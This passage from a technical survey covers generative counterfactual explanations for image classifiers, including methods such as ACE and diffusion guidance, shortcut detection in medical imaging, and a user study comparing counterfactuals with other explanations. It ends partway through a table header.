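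$$u=\cos(30°)\,v+\sin(30°)\,\frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|}\approx 0.87\,v+0.5\,\frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|}$$

Here $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ at right angles to $v$. Because $u$ is so close to $v$, a small step along $u$ still raises the ordinary classifier's probability for the target class.

The method assumes that the robust classifier only cleans up the examined classifier's gradient. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested this on 100 images and found that 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart. The method therefore almost always uses the projection, and the paper concludes that the resulting changes cannot be attributed to the examined classifier alone. Most of what a viewer sees probably comes from the robust classifier, even though the formula gives it the smaller share (0.5 against 0.87), because the examined classifier's gradient alone had produced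 almost no visible change.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied its method to a random classifier, whose gradients carry no information about the target class. The method's projection still took meaningful directions from a second, robust classifier, which the paper calls undesirable. A developer would then see plausible features of the target class that the examined classifier does not use.

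The same doubt affects one of the comparisons by Augustin and colleagues. For each of three ordinary networks, they edited pictures so that the network would classify them as stupas or churches. All three sets of edits mainly changed roofs and towers, which they took as a sign that all three networks treat these structures as the most important feature. But the same robust classifier guided all three sets of edits, so it could have caused the similarity. Their user study doesn't resolve this. Its 20 participants judged 62.0% of the changes meaningful, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two older methods, but one of those methods works only on robust classifiers.

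*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* proposes a replacement called consensus guidance, which it says substantially reduces the influence of an auxiliary classifier. The method relies on diffusion models that can generate a requested class or follow a text description. Such a model has already learned what a church looks like, so it could also introduce features of its own. Augustin and colleagues avoided this risk by using a diffusion model trained without class labels.

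### Attacking through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use no second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack but places a filter between the picture and the classifier. The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to the picture up to step $\tau$ and then removes it with a diffusion model. The attack looks for the picture $x'$ that minimises

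$$L_{\mathrm{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

where $y'$ is the target class. A faint pattern that the filter erases never reaches the classifier, so the attack has to find changes that survive the filter. DiME, by contrast, steers the denoising itself. On small portraits, ACE uses 5 of 50 denoising steps for the filter and 50 attack steps.

The filter may also alter features unrelated to the prediction, such as the hairstyle when the goal is to add a smile. In a second stage, ACE therefore restores the original image outside a mask, as FastDiME does, and uses the diffusion model to blend the restored and edited regions. This brings the result closer to the original, as Freiesleben's closeness criterion requires.

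ACE changed a smile classifier's prediction for 99.9% of the portraits. On ImageNet, its success depended on the distance measure $d$. For the pair zebra and sorrel, ACE changed the prediction for 47% of pictures when $d$ was the sum of absolute changes and for 81% when it was based on squared changes. Jeanneret and colleagues found that absolute changes lead to small, local edits and squared changes to broader ones. A developer who suspects a cue that covers the whole picture would therefore do better with squared changes.

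They also tested two of their explanations on new photographs. Some counterfactual portraits suggested that the smile classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. The age classifier's answer changed from young to old when one person frowned. The photographs contained no generated pixels, so hidden noise from the attack cannot explain the results. This is strong evidence for those cues, although the tests covered very few people and only cues that the researchers could see.

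Others have found that the filter doesn't always work. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists non-convergence and adversarial counterfactuals among ACE's weaknesses and instead uses SCE, the same group's extension of ACE. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which covers models that predict a number instead of a class, however, describes ACE's explanations as coherent.

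### Searching along the image manifold

Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers call this part the image manifold and picture it as a thin, curved sheet in a space with one dimension per input value. An adversarial change usually leads off the sheet. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, keep the search for a counterfactual near the sheet by changing the coordinates. They raise the target class's score by adjusting the code $z$ from which a generative model $g$ produces the picture, instead of adjusting the pixels directly.

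The effect follows from the chain rule. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient in the code changes the picture by approximately

$$\delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_x S$$

The matrix $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ enlarges changes that the generator can produce with a small change in the code and shrinks the others. Suppose one unit of code widens a smile by 5 units in pixel space but changes a noise pattern by only 0.01, and the classifier is 100 times as sensitive to the noise as to the smile. A step in pixel space would favour the noise by 100 to 1. A step in the code changes the smile in proportion to $5^2=25$ and the noise in proportion to $100\times 0.01^2=0.01$, so it favours the smile by 2,500 to 1. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023)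 likewise attributes the benefit to steps that stay close to the manifold's surface.

Adversarial attacks can also search the manifold of realistic images. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a method for generating "natural adversarial examples" has exactly the same objective as a counterfactual method if both use the same generator and may change every feature. Staying on the manifold makes a counterfactual image realistic, but the classifier may still misclassify it.

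### When the real cue is invisible

All these remedies treat invisible changes as noise. Whether that is right depends on why adversarial examples exist, which researchers disagree about. According to Freiesleben's survey, one theory places them in rare regions that neither training nor test pictures cover, another attributes them to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, as in the example with 150,528 inputs, and a third places them slightly outside the real data. If any of these is right, removing invisible changes probably loses little information about the training data. But Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training pictures that predict the label well, even though people do not use them. In that case, an invisible change can be the correct explanation of a classifier's decision.

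In one version of the linear classifier, all the weights are +0.01, so the score depends only on mean brightness. In another, the weights are the same size but their signs follow the faint grain of one camera. Either score moves by 5.9 when every input shifts by one grey level in the direction of its weight's sign. Suppose the brightness classifier separates owls from gulls at a mean of 0.45. An owl picture with a mean of 0.3 then has to become 38 grey levels brighter before the answer changes, which the developer can see. If the camera's grain is only one grey level strong, adding or removing it takes a change of one level, which the developer can't see. Both classifiers use a real shortcut that works on every new photograph from the same sources, and the invisible cue can be just as influential as the visible one. Whether the counterfactual image shows the shortcut depends on how much the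 cue varies between photographs.

The remedies would tend to hide the grain shortcut. A robust classifier has learned to ignore changes of this size, so its gradient points in other directions. In the manifold search, the generator changes the grain very little, so $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ suppresses changes to it. Jeanneret and colleagues want ACE's filter to remove high-frequency information and to produce pictures typical of the training data, but these aims conflict here because the camera's grain is both high-frequency and typical.

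The search might then fail, which a low flip rate would reveal. The result is more misleading if the classifier also responds weakly to something visible, such as the shape of a beak. The search can then succeed by exaggerating the beak, and the developer would conclude that the classifier recognises owls by their beaks. This is a prediction based on how the methods work, and an experiment that planted a faint grain and ran all three remedies on it would test it.

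### Tests that separate the cases

A quick test is to subtract the original picture from the counterfactual image, use a blur to split the difference into a coarse part and a fine part, and add each part to the original separately. Suppose the score is −3 for the original and +3 for the counterfactual image. If adding only the coarse part gives −2.8 and adding only the fine part gives +2.5, the visible coarse edit had almost no effect, and the faint fine residue changed the classifier's answer. The test doesn't show whether the residue is a real cue or a quirk of this particular network.

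Applying the same change to other images shows whether the classifier responds to it in general or only on one picture. Even a change that works on every picture may have nothing to do with the training data. In the linear example, the one-level change adds 5.9 to the score of any picture, whatever the weights are. Jeanneret and colleagues mention that attackers also make universal noise patterns that fool a network on many different pictures.

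The developer therefore has to look for the pattern in real photographs. One way is to average the changes towards "owl" over many pictures, so that details specific to one picture cancel out. Multiplying this average pattern with an unedited test picture, input by input, and adding up the products gives a total that measures how much of the pattern the picture contains. If the average totals for real owls and real gulls differ by one standard deviation, a threshold halfway between them identifies $\Phi(0.5)\approx 69\%$ of the pictures correctly, so the pattern is a real cue. An accuracy of 50% would suggest a quirk of the network. The test pictures must come from the same sources as the training pictures, because a shortcut based on one camera is missing from pictures taken with another.

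A more demanding version is to train a new network only on edited pictures. The developer adds the faint change towards "owl" to pictures of gulls and labels them "owl", then does the reverse for owls, so every label looks wrong to a person. If the new network still classifies unedited photographs better than chance, the faint patterns must carry information that generalises. Ilyas and colleagues based their argument on a test of this kind.

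To test whether a classifier relies on a specific cue, such as compression or grain, the developer can make that property equal in all the training pictures, retrain, and apply the old changes to the new network. If they no longer work, the original classifier had probably learned to respond to them from the cue. New invisible changes will almost certainly work on the new network, since they exist for any linear classifier with 150,528 weights of this size, so finding some does not show that the shortcut survived.

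When a second classifier guided the edit, the developer should also repeat the procedure with the examined classifier's weights set to random values. Any meaningful edits that remain come from the guide or the generator. Using two different robust classifiers as guides would also help, because changes that appear with only one are suspect.

### Retraining on the counterfactual images

Recent work also uses counterfactual images to repair the classifier, which makes the distinction less important. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, by Bender and colleagues, a teacher compares each picture with its counterfactual and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. The counterfactual is then added to the training data, with the new label if the feature has changed and the original label if it hasn't. For example, a counterfactual meant to make a blond woman "not blond"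 sometimes shows a blond man instead, and the teacher keeps the label "blond". The developer then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

The teacher doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. If an altered owl photograph looks unchanged, a person will still label it an owl, and it returns to the training data with that label. This is adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to ignore the faint pattern whether it was a camera's grain or a quirk of the classifier. It could do harm if the pattern was legitimate, such as a fine texture that distinguishes two kinds of wood. The teacher can also be another model trained on data without the shortcut, which could recognise such a texture.

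In Bender and colleagues' experiments on five datasets, the method outperformed the alternatives. It measures progress by the share of counterfactual images that the teacher accepts instead of by ordinary test accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared the method in 2026 with four other correction methods, using little data and very strong shortcuts, and found it the most consistently effective. Delzer and Bender, who wrote the study, had also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent confirmation.

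## What have generative counterfactuals exposed in medical image classifiers?

A counterfactual image helps only if somebody can see and name what changed. This can be difficult with medical images, because classifiers sometimes use cues that specialists cannot see. The best-known example is a patient's race, which radiologists generally assume they cannot tell from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary neural networks can predict it with high accuracy.

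### Recognising race from X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. The networks had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other networks recognised race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

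The researchers then tested whether ordinary factors could predict the answer. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and disease labels scored at most 0.61. Simple models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at best. The summary table also lists a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. It scored 0.75, a large drop that the text does not discuss.

These tests make it unlikely that any one of the suspected cues is the main cause, but many weak cues can add up, as the 25 statistics that separated two image collections did earlier. By the same arithmetic, ten independent cues as informative as the disease labels (0.61) would together reach 0.81, and 45 would reach 0.97, though none would look suspicious alone.

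Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps only the spatial frequencies inside a circle around the centre of the Fourier spectrum, and a high-pass filter removes them. By the usual convention, a circle with a diameter of 10 contains waves completing at most five cycles across the picture. With the low-pass filter, performance fell clearly only at a diameter of about 10, which left the picture very blurry. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

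So both the coarse and the fine detail carry the information. But the researchers trained new networks on the filtered X-rays, as in the earlier tests on reduced web pictures, so the results don't show which frequencies the original networks used.

Attempts to locate the signal in one part of the image also failed. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps had highlighted lowered the AUC from above 0.9 to as low as 0.67. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps contributed nothing, which seems slightly harsh. The drop is considerable, so the maps may have found informative regions, though they did not show what the networks used there.

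### Machine settings and other explanations

Gichoya and colleagues thought the networks were unlikely to rely on differences in how hospitals image different patients, because the networks worked across hospitals, and networks trained on pictures from a single machine or hospital also did well. They also presumed that, in two of the three collections, the way staff took the X-rays did not depend on the patient's race.

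Later work, however, suggests that part of the signal AI uses to recognise race comes from how staff take and process the X-ray, and not only from the patient's body. Lotter reported in 2024 that acquisition parameters, the settings and conditions under which staff take an X-ray, influence how AI recognises race. He also found that reducing their influence reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites this result, along with another 2024 study in which training on altered copies of the images improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

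In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the signal for race lies in the grey values and not in any anatomical structure. A count of how many pixels have each grey value is a global image statistic, so no heatmap could show that a network used it. Gichoya and colleagues had tested a much simpler version, the average brightness of different tissues, which scored 0.5, no better than guessing.

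A network's ability to recognise race does not show that a diagnostic classifier uses race. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities, but they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes further than their experiments support.

### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of the picture

In the first year of the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

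The cause was the training data, in which researchers had often combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, quotes Janizek's name for this, "worst-case confounding". It lets a network "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". In the earlier example, both hospitals had some sick and some healthy patients, which limited how much the hospital revealed about the diagnosis. If one source contains every infected patient and the other contains none, a network can identify the COVID-19 cases by recognising the source, without using the lungs.

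Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers audited hundreds of models using heatmaps, generative models that transform X-rays, and manual image edits. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* confirms that the generative models were GANs. Some of the heatmaps highlighted medically relevant areas, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to worry.

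An image-translation GAN learns to turn images from one group into images that could belong to another, here from "no COVID-19" to "COVID-19". Unlike with StylEx, if the GAN learns only from the two groups, its edits show how the groups differ, whether or not a given classifier uses the difference. These edits are still useful under worst-case confounding, because every consistent difference between the groups is a possible shortcut. The hand edits and the tests on new data then link the differences to the classifiers' answers.

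This audit therefore has the broadest support from other methods. However, DeGrave and colleagues found that one of those methods, testing a model on outside data, is not enough to ensure that the model uses medically relevant signs. For instance, if hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients lying in bed, a classifier that responds to the patient's position will pass the test at every hospital.

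Later work found global cues in the same kind of data without using counterfactual images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the image collection contains that shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

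This result is encouraging for carefully assembled data, but the test covers only the differences for which somebody has built a detector. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. It gives patient positioning and text annotations as examples, and notes that more data does not necessarily help.

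### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Counterfactual images suit skin photographs better than heatmaps do, because colour and pigment patterns overlap or spread over the whole picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two came from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two were phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, or SSCD), and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was modelled on the winning design in a 2020 competition.

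They used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in total, based on Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN method described earlier that alters an image to raise or lower the classifier's score. The published version may also alter attributes that don't affect the classifier, so they changed the training to discourage this. Their version also preserves fine details such as hair better.

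From each original picture, the generator made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant, and the dermatologists compared the two. This is a useful precaution because any flaw the generator adds to every picture should appear in both versions.

Two dermatologists then worked independently through thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They first said which picture looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words what differed. The researchers counted an attribute as pointing towards "malignant" if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and as pointing towards "benign" if the reverse was true.

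| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic pictures | Known to medicine |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Known to medicine |
| Irregular pigment network | Used by DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic pictures | Known to medicine |
| Pinker skin around the lesion | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Probably an artefact |
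| Darker picture, cooler colours | Influenced SIIM-ISIC | Probably an artefact |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic pictures, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Unclear |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either direction | Unclear |
| Skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Unclear |

The attributes marked "unclear" might contain some medical information. Brown spots can reflect age or sun exposure, and hair and grooves can indicate the body part shown. But DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that establishes these attributes as signs doctors commonly use.

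The pink tint is a non-spatial cue. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) quotes DeGrave as saying that it could come from the picture's lighting or colour balance. The researchers tested the tint's effect by shifting the colour of every dermoscopic picture by a fixed formula, without using a generator. Pinker pictures made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. Because the same tint has opposite effects on the two classifiers, those effects probably reflect accidents of their training data and not anything about melanoma.

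The experiment also shows that how often an attribute changes is a poor guide to how much it affects a classifier. The dermatologists noted a change in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, where pinkness differed in the same direction in 42% of pairs. But the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by as much as 0.17. An attribute can appear often because the generator can change it easily. DeGrave and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of the effects directly.

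The researchers could not test most of the other attributes this way, because they knew of no reliable method to add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The only evidence for those attributes comes from the generated images.

### How far the doctors agreed with the classifiers

The researchers measured agreement on which picture looked more malignant with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

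$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of pairs in agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a dermatologist and a classifier agree on 80 of 100 pairs and chance would give 50, kappa is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$. If they agree on 40, kappa is −0.2.

The classifiers generally agreed with the dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm, whose agreement values were negative on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. It treated darker lesions as more likely to be benign, while dermatologists treat them as more likely to be malignant. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both collections, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier whose counterfactual images look medically sensible is therefore not necessarily a good one.

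This kappa measures how well each dermatologist agrees with a classifier, not whether the two dermatologists described the same differences in the same pair, which matters more for the list of attributes. Two people can agree that a picture looks more malignant while one notices the pigment and the other the redness around it.

### Eight tasks and a panel of experts

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to a wider range of tasks, including some that no doctor can perform from the picture alone. For each task they trained the classifier and the generator on the same pictures, then ranked the style coordinates by how often changing each one moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. A panel then examined animations of the top coordinates. It included machine-learning engineers, social scientists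 and a clinical specialist for each type of image.

The table gives examples and describes each attribute in the direction that raised the prediction. The status column sorts the panel's comments into three outcomes.

| Prediction | AUC | Attribute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, photograph of the eye | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known to medicine |
| Low haemoglobin, photograph of the eye | 0.791 | Fainter surface vessels | Known to medicine |
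| | | Thicker eyeliner | Probably an artefact |
| High blood sugar, photograph of the eye | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Unexplained |
| | | Thinner ring around the cornea | Probably an artefact |
| Smoking, photograph of the retina | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known to medicine |
| High blood pressure, photograph of the retina | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known to medicine |
| Male sex, photograph of the retina | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Unexplained |
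| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.969 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known to medicine |
| | | Darker picture | Probably an artefact |
| Black race, chest X-ray | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Unexplained |
| | | Smaller upper lungs, lower collarbones | Probably an artefact |

The rediscovered signs are useful as controls. The generator was given no description of a cataract, yet the method produced the spokes that eye doctors look for.

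Eyeliner is an unusually clear shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eye make-up. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and its prediction of "female" rose with the eyeliner too. This supports the panel's explanation, but it is not an independent test because it uses the same classifier and generator.

The darker X-rays are a global cue. The panel suspected that they came from portable machines, which staff use at the bedside for sicker patients and whose pictures vary more in quality. If so, the classifier was partly detecting that staff had judged the patient too ill to go to the X-ray department. The paper describes the cue inconsistently, as over-exposed, darker pictures in the results section, underexposure in the abstract and low exposure in the discussion. Darkening ordinary X-rays in software, as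 the dermatology audit did with colour, would show whether the classifier responds to darkness, and in which direction. Lang and colleagues instead suggest training separate models for bedside and standard X-rays.

Lang and colleagues checked the attributes mainly against published research, so the known signs have support from outside the method. The suspected artefacts and the unexplained associations remain hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues say their method was not designed to establish causes. They also say they used only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and blood sugar had AUCs of about 0.7. A doctor may still learn little about a patient from an attribute that strongly affects one of these weaker classifiers.

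### Explanations that come after the image

The panel's interpretations show how easily experts can explain a result once they have seen it. In the race classifier, a higher collarbone lowered the prediction of "Black". The panel thought of bedside X-rays, in which the collarbones appear higher. But Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel would have expected more bedside X-rays of them and the opposite effect. It then suggested that this collection might be unusual, since its bedside X-rays had a higher ratio of White to Black patients than its standard ones. Another proposed explanation, a curved spine caused by low bone density, would also have led to the opposite effect. Lang and colleagues report all of this and call for further investigation.

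The panel's interpretation of the ring around the cornea follows the same pattern. Both the ring and high blood sugar tend to become more common with age, so we would expect a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar, but the classifier associated it with lower blood sugar. The panel's explanation was that the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier. That is plausible, but age could have explained the opposite result.

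As a safeguard, the experts could write down which way they expect each attribute to shift the prediction before they see the classifier's response. The dermatologists came closer to this because they described the differences without knowing which picture the classifier called malignant. The panel in the other study discussed each attribute together with the prediction it affected.

Lang and colleagues consulted one ophthalmologist for the eye images and one chest radiologist for the X-rays, so their study cannot show whether a second specialist would have described the changes the same way. They also report changes in some counterfactual images that the experts could see but could not describe or explain. These failures are informative because a method that produced only familiar signs would be suspect.

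*Explaining counterfactual images* (Traynis, 2023), a commentary on the dermatology audit, concludes that physicians' expertise makes it easier to audit such classifiers. Traynis had also sat on the panel of the eight-task study, so this conclusion is informed but not fully independent. However, Xu, Hu and colleagues, who study how lay people and doctors use explanations of AI diagnoses, point to evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on a model.

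### What the generator adds or leaves out

All the generators learned from data with the same links between cue and label that may have misled the classifier. In the dermatology audit, for example, darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs and always pointed towards "malignant". The classifiers might treat dark skin as a warning sign, or they might respond to dim lighting. The generator can mix the two, and DeGrave and colleagues say that their images cannot show which is responsible. Both possibilities are worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly. The effect was strongest for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on pictures of light skin.

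Generative counterfactuals also depend on the amount and variety of data. Lang and colleagues warn that their kind of generator works best on standardised images and can struggle with clinical skin photographs, whose backgrounds and lighting vary. The dermatology audit trained its generators for clinical photographs on only 889 images. It used a different GAN method, so the warning may not fully apply, but its findings on dermoscopic images are probably more reliable than those on clinical photographs.

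A generator can also invent anatomy. The dermatologists removed pictures with visible flaws, such as marks that look like water droplets, before the analysis, but this cannot remove a change that looks natural but could not occur in a patient. According to a review cited in *When expertise fails*, the field still has no standard clinical benchmarks for whether a synthetic medical image is biologically valid as well as visually plausible. According to Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, generators with too few constraints on how to transform a scan can also make changes irrelevant to the diagnosis.

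Plausible generated images may show signs of disease too clearly. In *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis*, a dermatologist identified the type of lesion in 89% of pictures made by a diffusion model and 40% of the original photographs. Only one dermatologist took part and the pictures were not counterfactuals, but the result suggests that generators can draw lesions that look more typical than real ones. Experts shown such pictures would readily find familiar signs, and might overestimate how much the classifier relies on them.

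The opposite error is to miss a cue that the generator never drew or that nobody noticed. In the race task, the three attributes in the table are all anatomical features that a radiologist can point to. But Gichoya and colleagues trained networks that recognised race from filtered X-rays with no recognisable anatomy. They also removed the brightest parts of the X-rays to eliminate information about bone density, and the networks still scored about 0.95. Neither result contradicts the finding about conspicuous bones, because a classifier may use the bones when they are visible even if it can manage without them. But a classifier could also use a fine pattern spread over the whole X-ray. If the generator reproduced such a pattern, it might be among the changes that the experts could not describe.

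## Do counterfactual images find more shortcuts than heatmaps do?

A direct test would use both tools on a classifier with a known shortcut and see which one leads people to it. The studies below each do part of this. One has carefully planted biases and 240 participants but no heatmap group. Two others use clustered heatmaps or counterfactual images on the same classifiers but do not ask anyone to find the shortcut.

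### Peekies and Stretchies

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a model's biases better than its predictions alone do. They generated images of two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, towards the middle of its body, and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. The position of the legs is a number between 0 and 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so in the overlap the legs do not reveal the class, and a classifier gains from using other features.

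The researchers planted two biases, one in block shape and one in the animal's colour. Peekies mostly had cube-shaped blocks and Stretchies rounder ones, except where the legs were near the middle. Block shape therefore correlated with the class but added nothing to what the legs already showed. Colour did add information, because in the ambiguous range Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. This link gradually disappeared outside that range, which made it hard to spot. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

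Because the program can redraw an animal with a single property changed, Sixt and colleagues could measure what the trained model used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, the animal's colour 7.1% and the block shape 3.9%. Bending the body, which should be irrelevant, flipped 3.6%. Block shape explained 31% of the variation in how the score changed, while bending explained none because it pushed the score up or down at random, a difference that counting flips alone would have missed.

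The model was an invertible neural network, which can also run backwards and rebuild the exact picture from its internal features. Write $z=\varphi(x)$ for the features of picture $x$, and let a linear classifier with weights $w$ compute the score from them. A counterfactual image is then

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

and its score is higher by exactly $\alpha\|w\|^2$. This avoids some of the problems with generators, since the classifier itself draws the picture and no second network can leave out a detail the classifier uses.

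The researchers recruited 240 participants online, who watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. One group saw rows of counterfactual images in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. A baseline group saw 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The last group saw concept-based explanations, in which a program extracts recurring patterns from a hidden layer and highlights where they occur in example pictures. Everyone then judged five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Excluding answers that showed serious misunderstandings left 192 people. The table shows the share who judged each property correctly.

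| Property | Right answer | Counterfactual images | Predictions only | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

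Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactual images would beat the baseline, but the overall difference of 3.7 points was not statistically significant. More people found the colour bias with counterfactual images (82.3%) than with the baseline (59.2%). However, more people in the counterfactual group also believed that the background colour mattered (21.0%, compared with 4.2%). Both of these differences were significant, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned the tests in advance.

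The false alarms came from the pictures themselves. A separate network measured how much each property changed along the rows, on a scale from 0 to 1. The legs changed by 0.66 on average, block shape by 0.62 and the animal's colour by 0.44. The background changed by only 0.045, but 21 people noticed, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. Viewers looking for shortcuts in real pictures face the same problem, because they cannot tell from the size of a faint change in tint whether it is a side effect or the reason for the prediction.

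Some of the advantage with colour may therefore arise because people who saw counterfactual images were readier to call any visible change relevant. Somebody who called all five properties relevant would find every bias and be right about three of the five. A simple correction is to subtract the false alarms about background colour from the correct answers about the animal's colour. This leaves 61 points for counterfactual images and 55 for the baseline, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 6.

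The concept group did worse than guessing. Many of its members expected a relevant feature to be fully highlighted in every picture. One wrote that when the animal is highlighted, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Heatmaps have the same ambiguity, and Sixt and colleagues made the properties overlap to challenge heatmaps. But the highlighted regions belonged to concepts that were only weakly correlated with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34), so a good heatmap might have done better.

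Many people in all three groups also reasoned that colour could not matter because they had seen blue Stretchies, and most of them missed the colour bias. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too, so people would probably make this error with any tool.

### Correcting a classifier without naming its shortcut

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the repair method described earlier, does not require the teacher to name the shortcut. In an October 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues compared it with four correction methods that need group labels. A group label records a picture's class and whether it contains the shortcut, so someone must find the shortcut before the pictures can be labelled.

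Two of the four methods come from research on robust training. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives the most weight to the groups with the largest errors. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from the network's features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Bender and colleagues gave all four methods perfect group labels and gave CFKD none.

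The score is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on four groups, since each of the two classes appears with and without the shortcut. A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut gets the two common groups right and the two rare groups wrong, and scores about 50%. In four of the datasets, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of 1,000 pictures. The fifth, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, and its natural shortcut is size. Growing follicles have more layers of cells than primordial ones, but they are usually larger too, so sorting by size alone would be right for 82% of the pictures.

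| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best rival | CFKD |
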